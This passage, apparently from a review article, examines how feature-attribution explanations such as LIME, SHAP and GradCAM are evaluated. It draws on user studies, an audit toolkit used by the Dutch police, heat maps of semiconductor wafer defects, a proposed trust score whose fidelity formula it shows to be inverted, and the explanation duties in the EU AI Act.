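Removing only the flag from the first row produces a drop of 1 in both models. A test that does this would therefore assign a comprehensiveness of 1 to an explanation that ranks the flag first, whichever model it explains. Exact Shapley values with a baseline of zeros use all four rows. They give the flag the full credit of 1 in the first model and split that credit equally between the flag and TCP in the second. The explanations differ even though the models agree on every real connection.

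Whether to restrict a test to possible records depends on the test's purpose. An analyst who wants to understand alarms on normal traffic doesn't need the last row. But if a faulty sensor can produce records like it, a test that leaves them out will miss a real difference between the models.

Two models with equal outputs get the same gradient explanation only if their gradients also agree. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v, where every valid input has v = 0. Both functions return 0 on these inputs, but their slopes with respect to v are 0 and 1.

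### An experiment with realistic query points

El-Mahmoud and colleagues then compared standard LIME with a version that samples according to the protocol and repairs records that break the rules. They made 12 comparisons, using four datasets and three kinds of classifier (a neural network and two ensembles of decision trees). To measure repeatability, they ran each method several times and calculated the overlap between the lists of top features, where 1 means identical lists.

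| Comparisons | Standard LIME, average overlap | Rule-respecting LIME, average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Six in which standard LIME was perfectly repeatable | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| The other six | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The paper emphasises the first row, where perfect repeatability was lost. In the second row, repeatability improved in all six comparisons. The choice of query points clearly affects repeatability, but not in a consistent direction.

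Faithfulness also changed. The team measured it by replacing top-ranked features with their average values and correlating the drop in output with the size of the attributions. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with neural networks. LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07 for the neural networks but rose from 0.38 to 0.49 for a random forest, one of the tree ensembles.

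A lower score here does not show that the rule-respecting explanations are worse. Replacing features with averages can itself create impossible records, and the team did not measure how often this happened or how often standard LIME broke the rules. They also changed the sampling and added the repairs at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of impossible records from that of drawing different neighbours.

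## Evidence from use: people, case reports and legal duties

Developers use attributions to answer practical questions, such as whether an error in the training data has affected a model. A good score in a testing pipeline is useful to them only if the explanation also helps them find the right answer, and whether it does depends heavily on the question.

### Finding an error in the training data

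In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced an error into data about adults' incomes. They replaced the ages of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 with the average age, 38. Developers often fill in missing values with an average, and a model trained on the result can wrongly learn that 38-year-olds have high incomes. The task was to identify which models had been trained on the corrupted data.

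The team first trained an "agent", a separate machine-learning model, to do this using the information a person would see. They then gave the task to 80 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 20 for each kind of information. Each person practised on 15 examples, with feedback after every five, then judged another 15 without feedback. Each example combined the results for 1,000 data points in scatter plots.

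| Information shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| GAM (one curve per feature) | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

People did significantly better with SHAP or GAM than with LIME or the predictions alone. This is probably because SHAP scores each person's age separately, so people aged exactly 38 stand out in a scatter plot, while LIME averages the model's behaviour over a wider range of ages. However, SHAP's 27-point lead over the predictions alone may overstate its benefit. If half of the examples contained the error, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, which is also better than the predictions-only group did.

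The ranking of methods changed when Chen and colleagues asked people whether increasing a feature would increase the model's output. Participants were right 69.4% of the time with LIME, 48.6% with no explanation, 45.7% with GAM and 41.4% with SHAP. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because a SHAP score compares a case with a baseline, whereas LIME's coefficients approximate a slope. If a pipeline produced a single ranking of SHAP and LIME for all purposes, that ranking would be wrong for one of these tasks.

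The agent identified the helpful methods in both tasks, so a simulation like this can narrow the options before an expensive user study. But the agent needs many models with known errors to learn from, and its accuracy does not predict how well people will do.

### Do more faithful explanations help more?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this by controlling how correct the explanations were. They generated random curves and added either a peak or a valley to each. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether the added feature was a peak or a valley. The random curves already had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heat map to see which one determined the class.

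One group saw heat maps that highlighted the correct region. The other three saw maps shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region overlapped with the correct one. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

| Overlap | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
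| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues interpret the similar results at 70% and 55% as a threshold. Another explanation is that accuracy at 70% was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it could not fall much further.

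Even with perfect heat maps, many participants' accuracy stayed near chance, and 31 of 51 described the wrong pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct, so a satisfaction survey might not reveal a faulty method. The experiment used no real model or attribution method, and real methods make mistakes other than shifting a highlight sideways.

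Studies of real methods have found a weaker connection. Colin and colleagues, cited by Baer and colleagues, compared attribution methods on several image tasks and found no clear link between correctness scores and how well people could predict the model. On some datasets, people did worse with the higher-scoring methods. The heat maps differed in complexity, which may have hidden a benefit of correctness. A badly wrong explanation can therefore mislead people, but a higher metric score does not reliably mean that a method will help them more.

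*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch for counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would change the prediction. The researchers had 167 people rate 85 of these explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail, and compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining several metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. But with 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The average ratings also differed little between explanations, so there was little variation for the metrics to predict.

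*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, as judges in place of people. The judges predicted which of four size categories a model's output fell into. Their accuracy was 35.8% without an explanation, 38.3% with SHAP scores, and 39.2% with SHAP scores, metrics and a written explanation. These differences were not significant, although the judges' average confidence rose from 3.33 without an explanation to 3.92 with all three. Always choosing the most common category would have been right 48% of the time, so the judges were poor at the task in every condition, and the test is weak evidence about whether SHAP would help a competent user.

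An explanation also has to contain something its reader doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two studies in which AI helped people judge texts. All three kinds of explanation made people better at spotting deceptive texts, but they added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. An attribution that highlights "wonderful" in a film review can be faithful to the model, but the reader already knows that the word is positive.

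*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that saliency maps usually performed worse than other types of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps also did little to alert people to spurious cues they did not suspect.

### An audit tool for police text models

The Netherlands National Police needed a standard way to audit models that classify text or predict a number from it. Robeer, Bron and colleagues built an open-source toolkit for this at the police and Utrecht University, and describe it in *Explabox* (2025). The toolkit's reports are for developers, internal auditors, and legal and ethical oversight bodies.

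An audit has four steps. "Explore" describes the data, and "examine" measures the model's performance and lists its mistakes. "Explain" offers several explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. "Expose" changes the texts, for instance by adding typos or swapping male and female pronouns, and checks how the model responds.

These steps test the model but not the explanations. According to its documentation, Explabox uses LIME by default to explain a single prediction. It also lets users control random seeds and records the settings of each analysis, so an auditor can reproduce a result. Fixing the seed makes LIME return the same scores every time, but it doesn't make them more accurate, and it hides how much they vary between seeds. An auditor should therefore repeat important explanations with several seeds.

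An auditor could also build a group-invariance test on the pronoun swap by explaining both versions of each text and scoring the explanations. Robeer and colleagues describe the software but report no results from a police audit, so their paper is evidence of a practical need, but not of how often explanations fail in police work.

### Heat maps of faulty wafers

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested explanations on factory data. Their main dataset, WM-811K, contains 172,950 labelled maps, each showing which chips on a semiconductor wafer are defective. They trained four networks to recognise patterns of defects and paired each with an attribution method suited to its design. They used GradCAM for three networks and Attention Rollout for the fourth, the vision transformer ViT-Tiny. Attention Rollout combines the attention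 weights of all layers to estimate how much each part of the picture contributes.

The GradCAM maps for two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, hardly depended on the wafer. ResNet18's maps highlighted the upper left corner for every type of defect, so an engineer who relied on them would inspect the same corner of every wafer. The rank correlation between the maps and the positions of the defective chips was 0.04 for ResNet18 and 0.02 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.32 for ViT-Tiny. But both convolutional networks had a balanced accuracy (the average over the nine classes) of about 90%, ten points higher than ViT-Tiny's.

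Jia and colleagues ruled out several coding errors, such as explaining the wrong class or using gradients of zero. The choice of layer may be part of the problem. GradCAM uses a late layer, where the picture has shrunk to a coarse grid. The team notes that this grid has only 2 × 2 cells for Swin-Tiny, the third network with GradCAM. Standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink pictures by the same factor, so their maps would also have one cell per quarter of the wafer. Maps this coarse cannot trace a scratch or a ring. Repeating the test with an earlier layer would show how much of the failure comes from the choice of layer.

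The team then scored the maps by deletion, where lower is better, and ran two controls. One replaced the deleted pixels with a blurred version of the picture instead of zeros. The other explained all four networks with RISE, which hides random parts of a picture 4,000 times and gives high scores to pixels that are visible when the model's confidence is high.

| Network and its usual method | Usual method, zeros | Usual method, blur | RISE, zeros |
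|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, GradCAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18, GradCAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, GradCAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With zeros as the fill value, Attention Rollout was clearly the best of the usual methods. With blurring instead, it fell to third place and ResNet18's GradCAM came first, although GradCAM's maps highlighted the same corner of every wafer. The team argues that zeros suit this dataset because the background value is zero, whereas blurring can leave traces of a small defect. This is a good reason to prefer zeros here, but the change in ranking shows that the choice of fill can decide which method comes first, much as the choice of query points did in the intrusion-detection audit by El-Mahmoud and colleagues.

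RISE scored far better than the other methods on all four networks, so the networks respond to particular pixels that GradCAM missed. RISE had an advantage, though, because both it and the deletion test hide pixels by setting them to zero.

The results did not hold on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of products and materials on which annotators have marked the defects. There, GradCAM beat RISE on all three networks tested with both methods. ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlapped most with the marked defects but had the worst deletion score. These two results are compatible if the network relies partly on something other than the defect. This second study used only one training run per network, and Jia and colleagues present it as exploratory.

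### One number for trust

Organisations often want a single grade for an explanation. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a Trust Score that combines robustness R and fidelity F:

T = αR + (1 − α)F, with α = 0.5 by default

Robustness is high when the explanation barely changes after the tester adds noise to the input. Fidelity should be high when the top-ranked features drive the prediction.

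The following two profiles are invented. Method A is moderately good on both measures. Method B's explanations are nearly the same for everyone and list features that the model hardly uses.

| | Robustness | Fidelity | Trust Score, α = 0.5 | Trust Score, α = 0.7 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Method B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

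The two methods get the same Trust Score when the measures are weighted equally. If robustness gets more weight, as Ralinirina and colleagues suggest when non-technical staff will read the explanations, the misleading method, method B, scores higher. With a required minimum for each measure, method B would fail whatever the weights.

The published score has a more serious problem. Its formula for fidelity after replacing the top k features with their averages is

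F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. F_k is close to 1 when removing the features changes nothing. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a value near 1 in the opposite way, as a sign that the features matter.

The error affects the published results, which come from data on malnutrition in Madagascar with 253 records and 83 features. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by about 2%, and removing SHAP's changed it by about 16%, but LIME got the higher Trust Score, 0.812 compared with 0.729. The published averages match the printed formula, so the error is not just a misprint. Replacing F with 1 − F reverses the order, giving SHAP about 0.47 and LIME about 0.43.

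An empty explanation can also get a high robustness score. For some cases, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero when it explained XGBoost, a model made of decision trees. The team added a tiny constant to each score so the calculation would work. An explanation that is all zeros before and after noise is added then counts as perfectly stable. This may have contributed to SHAP's robustness score of 0.978 on XGBoost, the highest in the study.

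In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) proposes a single score for an AI system in use, the share of its decisions whose explanations fall below a quality threshold. He describes a fraud detection system with a share of 23% overall but 62% for the riskiest category, transactions above $10,000. This shows how an average can hide a failing group, but the case study is hard to rely on. Pathak reports that the share rose by 0.8 percentage points a week and that the trend line would reach 25% in week 50, but a line rising at that rate would have started at −15%, which is impossible for a share. His quality measure combines how much the top features cover, whether SHAP and LIME agree, and how stable the explanations are over time, but an explanation could do well on all three and still misdescribe the model.

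### What the EU AI Act requires

Dhaini and colleagues suggest that explanations whose quality differs between groups could breach the European Union's AI Act. Two of the Act's articles deal most directly with explanations.

Article 13 sets duties for providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed. They must make a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where relevant, the instructions for use must include information that helps to explain the output and must state how well the system performs for the groups of people on whom the deployer will use it.

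Article 86 lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes uses in hiring, credit scoring and policing.

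Neither article mentions differences in explanation quality between groups. Article 13 comes closest because it refers to performance for groups, but the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A fraud detector's purpose is to detect fraud, so the quality of its explanations would probably count as performance only if the provider had made explaining part of that purpose.

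A gap between groups could still matter indirectly. If a bank's explanations for women were so inaccurate that they misstated the main elements of a decision, each woman affected could argue that the bank had violated Article 86, even if men's explanations were equally bad. A small difference in comprehensiveness between two groups would not establish that anyone's explanation was unclear or meaningless. Article 86 also doesn't require an attribution method, so a deployer could explain a decision in other ways. The claim by Dhaini and colleagues could therefore hold in severe cases, but a significant result from their pipeline would not by itself demonstrate a breach of either article. Anti-discrimination law might apply separately.

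The main duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. Pathak writes that enforcement of Article 13 began on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it. According to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the chapter on high-risk systems, so deployers should check its start date separately.
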